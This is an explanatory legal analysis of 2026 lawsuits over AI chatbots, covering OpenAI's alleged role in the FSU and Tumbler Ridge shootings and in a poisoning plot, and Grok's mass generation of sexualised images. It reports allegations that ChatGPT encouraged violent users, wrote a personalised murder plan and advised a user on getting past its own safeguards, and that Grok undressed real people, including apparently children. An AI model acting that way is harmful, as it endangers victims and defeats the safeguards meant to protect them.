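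Plaintiffs usually cite *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a 1997 decision by a federal appeals court in Virginia. A contract killer who had bought *Hit Man*, a murder manual, murdered a Maryland woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. Their relatives sued the publisher, Paladin. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect Paladin from a claim of aiding and abetting murder, and the case settled in 1999 before trial.

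*Rice* is of limited help to Joshi because Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book to plan killings. The court thought a jury could have inferred that intent from the book itself, but it warned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that others could misuse information. Joshi accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, which is very different from intending to help people commit murder.

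Two cases about classified advertisements in *Soldier of Fortune*, a magazine for mercenaries and military enthusiasts, fit a negligence claim better. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), a customer had answered a man's "Gun for Hire" advertisement and hired him to have a business partner killed. The victim's sons won about $4.4 million, and the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in Florida, upheld the award. It held that a publisher can be liable without intending any harm if the advertisement on its face would alert a reasonable publisher to a clearly identifiable and unreasonable danger to the public, but that publishers do not have to investigate their advertisers. Three years earlier, in *Eimann v. Soldier of Fortune*, another appeals court had thrown out a $9.4 million verdict over a vaguer advertisement, in which a veteran offered to take "high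 risk assignments".

A single question about the FSU campus resembles the vague advertisement, but several months of conversations about loneliness, massacres, guns and the same campus look more like the explicit one. OpenAI can reply that piecing the conversations together is the sort of investigation that *Braun* said publishers could skip. Joshi has a decent answer, since she alleges that ChatGPT kept some memory of earlier chats and, days before the shooting, mentioned one about Ikner's recent conversion to Christianity. A company whose software uses a customer's history to make its replies friendlier will have trouble arguing that checking the history for signs of danger is too burdensome.

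One weakness of *Braun* as a precedent for Joshi is that it concerned an advertisement, and commercial speech gets less constitutional protection than other speech. A court might require more than negligence before holding a company liable for factual answers. It might also decide, as Judge Conway did in Garcia's case, that it is too early to say whether a chatbot's output is speech at all. Conway's ruling doesn't bind the judge in Tallahassee, which is in a different federal district in Florida.

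### Would a search engine have been enough?

Even if the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, Joshi still has to prove causation. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, she alleges a "direct causal connection" between OpenAI's carelessness and her injuries. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT gave factual answers drawn from public sources. This is partly an argument that the shooting would have happened even if ChatGPT had refused to answer.

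Florida's usual test for factual cause is whether the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. A jury would therefore compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had taken reasonable care, and the result depends on which precaution the jury has in mind.

A refusal to answer would probably have delayed a determined attacker by only a few minutes, since a common firearm's manual explains how it works and a student can learn when a campus building is busy by walking past it. Joshi's case is somewhat stronger for answers that gathered scattered material into a summary, because the gunman might not have done that work himself. It is stronger still for the alleged encouragement, which a search engine would not have provided, but that part of her case has the least evidence so far.

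The fact that a customer could have gone elsewhere doesn't always protect a defendant from liability. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court allowed a negligence claim against a shop that sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. Other shops sold rifles too, but the claim was based on the seller's carelessness towards this buyer. Still, somebody who has been thinking about an attack for months is more likely to keep looking after a refusal than a drunk man, who may well go home and sober up.

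If the precaution is human review, it hardly matters that the facts were available elsewhere, because Joshi can argue that the lost opportunity was a chance to intervene rather than to refuse an answer. But a filter had to flag the conversations, a reviewer had to recognise the danger, and the police or the university had to act in time. If each step had a 75% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all three is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. That falls short of "more likely than not", even though each step was likely to succeed. Jurors don't usually multiply probabilities, and a sympathetic jury may simply ask whether somebody should have noticed, but a defence expert could present the calculation.

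Joshi says that the last conversations took place on the day of the attack, so a reviewer who saw only those would have had very little time to act. The case for review therefore depends on conversations from the earlier months, when the signs were more ambiguous.

OpenAI can still argue that the shooting was a superseding cause. Joshi would reply that the attack was foreseeable, and that the danger of such an attack is what made the design careless.

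### What changes when a state sues

Florida has used the same chat logs in two other proceedings. On April 21, 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of harm. Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime can be charged as if they had committed it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, he would charge it with murder, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

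That theory would be hard to prove because ChatGPT isn't a person. Prosecutors would need to show beyond a reasonable doubt that someone at OpenAI had the guilty state of mind. Joshi's central allegation is that no human at the company reviewed the conversations. If she is right, it is hard to see who knowingly helped. The subpoenas could still matter for the civil cases if they produce documents about risks the company had foreseen. The investigation was continuing in June, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

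The state's civil suit is a more serious financial threat. Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Highlands County on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) repeats the FSU allegations in six paragraphs, partly by citing Joshi's suit, but it is mostly about advertising, children's data, false medical and tax advice, and emotional dependence.

Florida brings its first four counts under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. Florida therefore has to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, but not that any particular answer caused any particular death. The shooting is one piece of evidence, alongside suicides and bad advice, that ChatGPT was less safe than advertised. Arguments about search engines and superseding crimes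 don't rebut that kind of claim.

The First Amendment is also less useful to OpenAI here, because the state is objecting to what the company said about its product, and the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial advertising. OpenAI's better defence is probably that claims such as safety being "core to our mission" are too vague to mislead anyone. It could also point to any warnings it gave, though the state says the advertisements left out ChatGPT's tendency to make mistakes.

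Two of the four counts allege unfair practices. For those, the state must show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits don't outweigh. Florida also pleads negligence and gross negligence, and must prove causation for those claims, as Joshi must.

Florida's law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company realised, or ought to have realised, that it was treating people unfairly or deceiving them. The maximum total depends on how a court counts violations. It would be $2 million if the court counted 200 misleading advertisements, or $10 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million Floridians who used ChatGPT. A judge could award far less. Civil penalties go to the state, so a win for Florida wouldn't by itself pay Joshi anything.

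The state also asks the court to end what it calls a public nuisance. This claim lets a government point to a general danger instead of tracing each injury, but courts have sometimes refused to apply it to products. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law does not cover making and selling lawful products.

In the only reported ruling in Florida's suit, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had disclaimed any federal claims in its complaint to keep the case in state court.

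On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' allegation that ChatGPT has helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. It also notes that a similar consumer-protection strategy won $942 million from Meta.

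The eight states also allege public nuisance. They want penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT, and a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI meets certain safety conditions (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026). *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts the fines sought at up to $50,000 per violation. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers that many rival products lack. With Florida's case, nine state courts may now interpret nine consumer-protection laws on overlapping facts. OpenAI could win most of these cases and still face a large penalty in one.

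### A plan written for one user

James Gates, from North Carolina, survived an alleged poisoning in 2025. He has sued OpenAI and Altman, claiming that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to murder him. Bernard and Hendrix list his case among those filed in San Francisco on October 14, but Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) dates the filing to November 5. His lawyers expect the case to join the coordinated ChatGPT cases in California.

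Gates alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his wife's false beliefs that he was abusive and meant to leave her with nothing in a divorce. He says it then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him and escaping punishment, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. His suit alleges that ChatGPT contributed to both the motive, as in Adams's case, and the method, as in Joshi's. No court has tested the allegations, and "personalized plan" could describe anything from a detailed scheme to a few loosely related answers.

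If the description is accurate, the tailoring should help Gates. A request for help killing one's husband is dangerous on its face, so OpenAI could not easily claim that it had no way of knowing. The request corresponds to the explicit advertisement in *Braun*'s test. Causation should also be easier to prove, because although each fact in a plan may be public, a search engine doesn't choose the ones that suit a particular marriage and household. OpenAI could answer that his wife would have worked out a plan on her own, but that is a guess about her abilities and less persuasive than a web page containing the same sentence.

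The speech defence also weakens when information is tailored, though no court has drawn a clear line between tailored and general information. The usual reason for protecting dangerous books is that their many innocent readers would lose access if publishers feared being sued. A murder plan for one named victim has no innocent readers, so the public loses almost nothing if a model refuses to write it.

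The decision in *Rice* depended on the publisher's intent, and tailoring doesn't help a plaintiff prove intent, because a detailed plan is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted Gates dead. Tailoring could also complicate a strict liability claim, because individual advice looks more like a service than a mass-produced good. Joshi has already tried to deal with this by pleading that every copy of ChatGPT is uniform and that OpenAI doesn't customise it for anyone. That is consistent with relying on tailored answers if the product is the system and the answers are what it produces. If a judge rejected her position, both plaintiffs would be left with their negligence claims, where tailoring helps them most.

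The FSU conversations fall somewhere between what a reference book provides and the plan that Gates describes. ChatGPT allegedly identified the guns in Ikner's own photos and answered questions about his own campus, but Joshi quotes no message in which Ikner asked for help with an attack.

OpenAI says it has banned the user in Gates's case and is cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. If the ban came after the poisoning, it could not have protected Gates, so his lawyers will want to know what OpenAI's systems had flagged beforehand.

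## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: what OpenAI knew before the attack

Part of OpenAI's defence in the FSU case is that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and Joshi herself alleges that no human at the company reviewed his chats. OpenAI can't make quite the same argument about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, because it had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier over what she wrote. The suits over that shooting test whether a developer that notices a dangerous user has to tell anyone.

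### The decision in June 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for what a complaint calls "gun violence activity and planning" (quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond, 2026). Staff debated telling the police but decided against it, and the company closed the account. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

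On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports 27 injured.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in April. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in federal court in San Francisco on September 2, which brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. They accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

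The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators concluded that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September complaints add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. The lawyers plead Lehane's role "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but can't yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in "our original referral decision", and denied that public relations played any part. Kwon doesn't deny that the company made a decision, so the dispute seems to be about who made it and why.

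The plaintiffs could win on negligence without proving anything about Lehane. But California also lets a jury award punitive damages, meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, for malice, oppression or fraud. To get them from a company, a plaintiff must tie that conduct to an officer, director or managing agent. An investigator's honest misjudgment would not qualify, but an executive's decision to overrule the investigators to protect the brand might. The plaintiffs, as quoted by Claims Journal (2026), say OpenAI either ignored the risk of deaths or accepted it as a consequence of "protecting the corporate brand".

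OpenAI and the victims had tried mediation. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, blamed the thirty new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful. On September 21 the province announced its own suit in San Francisco. The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). It says any money it wins will support the town and help pay for a new school.

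The province will have to prove that a call to police probably would have prevented the shooting, not just that it could have. Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to seize someone's guns on safety grounds, and they would have had eight months to act, far longer than anyone had on the day of the FSU attack. But in that time a worried officer could also have visited, found nothing urgent and closed the file.

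### California or British Columbia

In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the victims' suits on the ground of *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case that a court elsewhere is better placed to hear. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records are in the province. This argument may also indicate whom OpenAI might blame at trial. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, replied that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report Van Rootselaar.

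A judge facing such a motion first checks that the foreign court could hear the case and offer a real remedy, then weighs convenience and each place's interest in the dispute. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court said that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less deference than a local plaintiff's. It also said judges should not ordinarily give much weight to foreign law being less generous. Both points help OpenAI. The plaintiffs' best answer is that they sued the company in its home city over a decision they say it made there.

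OpenAI would probably pay much less if it lost in Vancouver than if it lost in San Francisco. The Supreme Court of Canada capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in 1978, and inflation has since raised the cap to more than C$400,000. The cap doesn't cover the cost of care, which could be very high for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old with catastrophic injuries. Bereaved parents in British Columbia can recover very little for losing a child's companionship, whereas a California jury can put its own value on that loss. British Columbia also has no strict product liability, so a bystander there generally has to prove negligence. A California judge could keep the cases and still apply British Columbia law to some of the issues. The California court does not appear to have ruled on the motions about where the cases should be heard.

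### Two accounts of the same chats

In December OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It said that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's requests and had suggested professional help more than 500 times. The company also disputed the claim that updates in fall 2025 had made violent content easier to get. It said that she complained about the updates and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

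The province alleges that ChatGPT had a history of validating users in crisis and producing prohibited content. Two articles in the magazine Mother Jones, summarised in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), describe exchanges with the shooter. In one exchange, the chatbot reportedly called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and suggested improvements. In another, it reportedly advised her on getting past its safeguards.

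Both versions could be accurate. A count of refusals is hard to interpret without the total number of prompts, and a model that refused 1,800 requests could still have done serious harm in a few other replies. The figure may also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. If many of the refusals came from the second account, a lawyer will ask how a user could trigger so many without anyone looking at the account again. If most came before June 2025, they would support the investigators' alleged view that she was dangerous. The numbers probably help OpenAI most against the claim that it designed ChatGPT carelessly, and the fall in her usage supports an argument that she could get help elsewhere.

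The public may soon be able to check some of this. On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chats in the court papers sealed. She ordered the plaintiffs to file the papers publicly on December 8 with narrow redactions, mainly of operational guidance on weapons. The parties still have to propose how to handle the complete logs. To justify sealing, OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts what communications providers may disclose. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If that finding stands, OpenAI will find it harder to argue in later cases that the Act prevented it from reporting a user.

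### What *Tarasoff* requires of therapists

American law generally doesn't require people to control a stranger or warn the stranger's potential victims. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1976.

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff, who was in Brazil for the summer. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, found him rational and let him go, and the psychologist's superior ordered that nobody try again to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar killed her in October, and her parents sued.

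People are not usually liable for failing to control somebody else, but the court applied an exception for defendants who have a "special relationship" with either the dangerous person or the victim. It held that treating a patient creates such a relationship. A therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or who should have determined it under professional standards, must therefore take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. Depending on the facts, the therapist might have to warn the victim, call the police or do something else. The therapists objected that violence is hard to predict and that patients need confidentiality. The court replied that it expected only ordinary professional skill, and that confidentiality must give way when others are in danger.

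Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a boy who had threatened to kill some young child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court found no duty to warn because he had not identified a victim, and it thought general warnings to police and parents would do little good. Under a California statute in force since 1985, therapists can be liable for failing to protect others only if the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI draws on this history in its motion, arguing that it lacks the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person".

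A chatbot company resembles a therapist in a few ways. Users tell it things they tell nobody else, often for months, and its written record is better than a therapist's notes. OpenAI also employs people to assess threats, and if the plaintiffs are right, those people had already made the judgment that *Tarasoff* requires.

OpenAI differs from a therapist in more ways than it resembles one. It did not take Van Rootselaar on as a patient or examine her, and an investigator reading a log can't ask follow-up questions. A therapist has a few dozen patients, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom ask about everyday things such as recipes or spreadsheets. OpenAI can close an account, but it can't have anyone committed to a hospital. It could argue that it was closer to the campus police in *Tarasoff*, who questioned Poddar and let him go. The court held that the police had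 no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, and so no duty to warn her.

The most serious gap may be the lack of a named victim, since the public record doesn't show whether the June chats identified a person or a school. If they didn't, *Thompson* is a strong precedent for OpenAI. Its reasoning fits these facts imperfectly, though, because warning every parent in a neighbourhood about a threat to an unnamed child is very different from giving the RCMP the name of one user in a small town.

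California courts have recognised new special relationships since then. In 2018 the state's highest court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom, in a case about a student stabbed in a UCLA chemistry laboratory. But the court relied on the university's relationship with the victim. The children in Tumbler Ridge had no relationship with OpenAI, so their lawyers need to show that OpenAI had a special relationship with the attacker. A trial judge may be reluctant to extend *Tarasoff* that far without guidance from a higher court.

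The plaintiffs can avoid some of this difficulty because the special-relationship rule concerns failures to protect people from danger posed by someone else. A company that adds to the danger through its own conduct owes the ordinary duty of care. If ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar or helped her with weapons, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI increased the danger, which is close to the reasoning Judge Conway accepted in Garcia's case. OpenAI's comparison with therapists is a much better defence to the claim about the missing phone call than to a claim about ChatGPT's replies. Against a claim about the replies, the company would rely more on causation and its speech defence.

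Altman's apology doesn't settle the question of duty either, because people often regret not doing things that the law never required. He wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police, and a jury might hear that as an admission that the company made the wrong decision.

### Aiding and abetting after *Taamneh* and *Cox*

The plaintiffs' aiding and abetting claim has a different problem, because they must show that OpenAI knowingly helped the shooter. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal antiterrorism law. They said the companies' algorithms recommended the group's posts, and that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

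Justice Clarence Thomas, drawing on the common law, wrote that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a defendant who helped a great deal may be liable on weaker proof of knowledge. The companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user, and the plaintiffs didn't allege that it had planned this attack on their platforms. Failing to remove a user did not make them liable without an independent duty to do so. Thomas left room for liability where a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or the service is especially dangerous.

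The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can distinguish *Taamneh* because OpenAI's staff allegedly knew about one particular user, and because ChatGPT composed replies to her instead of hosting her posts. But OpenAI closed her first account after human reviewers learned about it in June 2025, and any later help went to a second account, which the company says it did not know about. Unless the logs or internal messages show otherwise, the period when OpenAI knew about her may not overlap with the period when it helped her. The plaintiffs might argue that whatever the automated systems detected on the second account counts as the company's knowledge, but courts have little experience with that argument.

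*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which the Supreme Court decided in March 2026, shows that a warning about a particular user may add little to this kind of claim. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices linking its subscribers' connections to pirated music. Cox disconnected very few of those subscribers, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The case concerned contributory liability, which holds one party responsible for another's copyright infringement. Thomas wrote for the Court that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve known infringers was not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept ordinary aiding and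 abetting as a separate basis for liability.

*Cox* is a copyright decision and doesn't control state tort law, but defendants will cite it alongside *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), in which the Court rejected a similar claim against gun makers. In all three cases, the Court distinguished knowing that some customers will break the law from helping them on purpose. A warning about one user proves that the company knew, but not that it wanted the user to succeed, and OpenAI had no apparent reason to want the attack.

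Negligence doesn't require intent, so a warning is far more useful in proving it. The warning makes the harm more foreseeable and the missing precaution easier to identify. A company that has read about one user's violent plans can act on that user alone, which is a small burden compared with monitoring everyone.

### When a victim gives the warning

In *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in April 2026, a woman alleged that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. She had reported him to the company, and because she was the person in danger, her report supplied the missing name of the potential victim. She could also ask OpenAI to keep his account closed, a much smaller step than calling the police.

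Judge Kahn's order to keep the account closed was temporary and required little of OpenAI, which had already suspended it. The order shows that a court can take a practical step before anyone is hurt, without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its maker resembles a therapist. It does not establish that OpenAI owed her damages or had a duty to act on her first report.

Negligent entrustment probably fits her situation better than aiding and abetting, because a supplier can be liable if it merely had reason to know that the recipient was likely to use the thing dangerously. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a Missouri mother phoned a gun shop and begged it not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one two days later, and she killed her father within the hour. The state's supreme court allowed the mother's negligent entrustment claim to proceed,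 and the shop later settled for $2.2 million.

A report that a particular man is using ChatGPT to stalk a particular woman is a warning of the same kind. OpenAI would object that an account is access to a service, not a "thing". A related Restatement rule may overcome that objection, since it covers letting someone take part in an activity the defendant controls. OpenAI's better argument is that ChatGPT adds less danger than a gun does. A gun is deadly in the hands of almost anyone who wants to kill, while a suspended user can write threatening messages without ChatGPT. Doe would need to show that ChatGPT made her ex-boyfriend more dangerous, for instance by feeding his delusions about her.

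Entrustment is a harder claim for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs because OpenAI banned the shooter's first account. They would have to show that OpenAI had reason to know who had opened the second. A simple check might have caught her if she used the same phone number or payment card, but it might not have if she used a new email address and a borrowed device. OpenAI has since promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, according to The News International, but federal evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove earlier negligence, so that companies aren't discouraged from fixing dangers.

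A duty to act on reports would also encourage false ones. An abusive man could report his former partner to cut off her access, and a company that feared being sued would be tempted to suspend her account before investigating. Reasonable care would probably require the company to check the chats before a long suspension.

### Does monitoring make a company worse off?

If OpenAI had never scanned Van Rootselaar's chats, there would have been no flag, no staff debate and no allegation that executives overruled a safety team. The plaintiffs' case would have been more like Joshi's. A cynical lawyer might therefore advise a developer not to scan users' chats.

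Suppose that 20 of a developer's users would each attack somebody in a given year if nobody intervened, and that monitoring and reporting them prevents half of the attacks. Suppose also that victims win 50% of their suits when the developer has a warning about the attacker on file, and 20% when it doesn't. If the developer monitors users and has a warning on file about every remaining attacker, it loses 10 × 0.5 = 5 suits. If it doesn't monitor them, it loses 20 × 0.2 = 4 suits, so it saves money even though there are ten more attacks.

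The invented 20% figure matters most. If courts treat a failure to monitor as negligent in itself, and victims win 40% of their suits against the unmonitored developer, that developer loses eight suits and monitoring becomes the cheaper choice. Courts can reach that result because negligence law covers what a defendant should have known. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court said a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. A developer that could cheaply scan for planned violence and chose not to would be in a similar position.

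That reply works only if the developer owes a duty. If a court decides that the duty to protect strangers begins when an employee actually learns of a threat, a developer that never looks for threats may never owe one. A claim of aiding and abetting has the same weakness because it requires knowledge, although courts sometimes treat defendants who deliberately avoided learning the truth as if they knew it. The safest rule for bystanders would require reasonable monitoring, with some tolerance for honest mistakes by the people who review the results.

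Too strong a duty would also do harm. Justice William Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, warned that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or be less open in it, and that more violence could result. Users can also leave, as OpenAI says Van Rootselaar threatened to do, perhaps for a service that monitors less or a downloaded model that nobody monitors. OpenAI said in April that it notifies the police when chats indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A threat made eight months before an attack might not meet that standard because the harm isn't imminent. Dropping "imminent" would lead OpenAI to report more future attackers, but also many more people who are angry or writing fiction.

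Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that incidents like this one show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A reporting law would take the decision away from executives who might worry about publicity, but if it applied only to threats that a company had found, companies would still have a reason not to look. Federal law already requires online services to report images of child sexual abuse that they learn about, but not to search for them. Many large services search anyway, which they can do fairly cheaply by matching files against databases of known images. Recognising a real threat in a conversation takes much more judgment, so developers may be less willing to search for threats unless the law gives them a reason to.

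## Grok's sexualized images and what SpaceX told investors

The misuse of Grok around the turn of 2026 happened largely in public, whereas OpenAI had to scan private chats to find Van Rootselaar's account. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. A user on X could ask Grok to undress a stranger in a photo, and Grok's account would post the altered picture publicly.

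The episode also shows what SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, told investors about misuse. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June, less than five months after the first lawsuits were filed.

### How many images

X introduced a feature for altering real photos on December 29, 2025, according to Newswav. Users needed only a short instruction, such as "put her in a bikini". The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Musk joined in at first, reposting generated pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

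There are two main estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), estimated that Grok made and posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. With help from AI, it classed 12,995 of the sample (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million. CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 images appeared to show children.

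The two totals are more consistent than they look, because the Times counted only images of women and covered a shorter period. CCDH's total includes almost two million images of women. heise online's *Analyses* describes the Times figure as a conservative reading of the data.

CCDH's main figure has a sampling error of about 1% either way. Its figure for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put it off by a fifth. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess consent, which is a larger problem for anyone counting legal claims. Musk's picture of himself, for example, might count as sexualised even though he plainly didn't object to it. The 3 million images also don't represent 3 million victims, because one person can appear in thousands of them. However, the estimates leave out images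 people made privately in Grok's separate app.

X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical barriers to undressing real people on January 14. The separate app still undressed real people after that, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Plaintiffs generally can't use such later fixes to prove negligence, but they can use them to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. xAI would have trouble explaining why it couldn't have added the January 14 barriers in December.

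### The suits and investigations

The plaintiffs in the first class action, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp.*, sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California on January 23. One plaintiff, a South Carolina woman, told the court that she posted a photo of herself fully clothed on January 2 and found the next day that Grok had used it to generate a new image of her, KQED reports. The women claim strict liability, negligence, nuisance, and violations of their rights of privacy and publicity (the right to control commercial use of one's likeness).

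xAI has lost two procedural rulings in the women's litigation. On July 30 a judge let the women keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). On September 28 a judge refused to move the case to Texas or pause it (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Neither ruling concerns whether xAI is liable.

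Lawyers filed a second class action in March on behalf of children. Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the firms bringing it, alleges that xAI refused to adopt the industry's standard protections against child sexual abuse material, and that some of the images came through outside apps that licensed xAI's technology. The lawyers have since added plaintiffs and accused a second developer, Stability AI. One new plaintiff says her stepfather used Grok to turn a childhood photo of her into about 7,000 explicit images (Lieff Cabraser). A third proposed class action, from August, alleges that xAI trained Grok on its own abusive outputs (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

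These are all proposed class actions until a judge certifies a class, which would let a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. xAI's design decisions affected every victim alike, which favours certification, but xAI can point out that consent and the severity of the harm vary from person to person. The decision on certification could affect the total cost more than any ruling on fault, because most victims who appear in only one image probably wouldn't sue on their own.

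Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection ordinances, naming SpaceX as a defendant alongside X and xAI. California's attorney general and several European regulators also opened investigations. A Minnesota law that took effect on August 1 bans services that let users generate such images without consent, with fines of $500,000 per violation, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI challenged the law with the US Justice Department's support, but a federal judge refused to block it on September 4 (Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026)). The law came too late to cover the January images, so it mainly raises the cost of any future episode.

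xAI has meanwhile sued one of its own users, a South Carolina man whom it accuses of generating child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that xAI is defending suits that argue the opposite about who is responsible. The positions don't strictly conflict, since both the user and the company can be liable for one image. But the man is unlikely to be able to pay for much of the harm.

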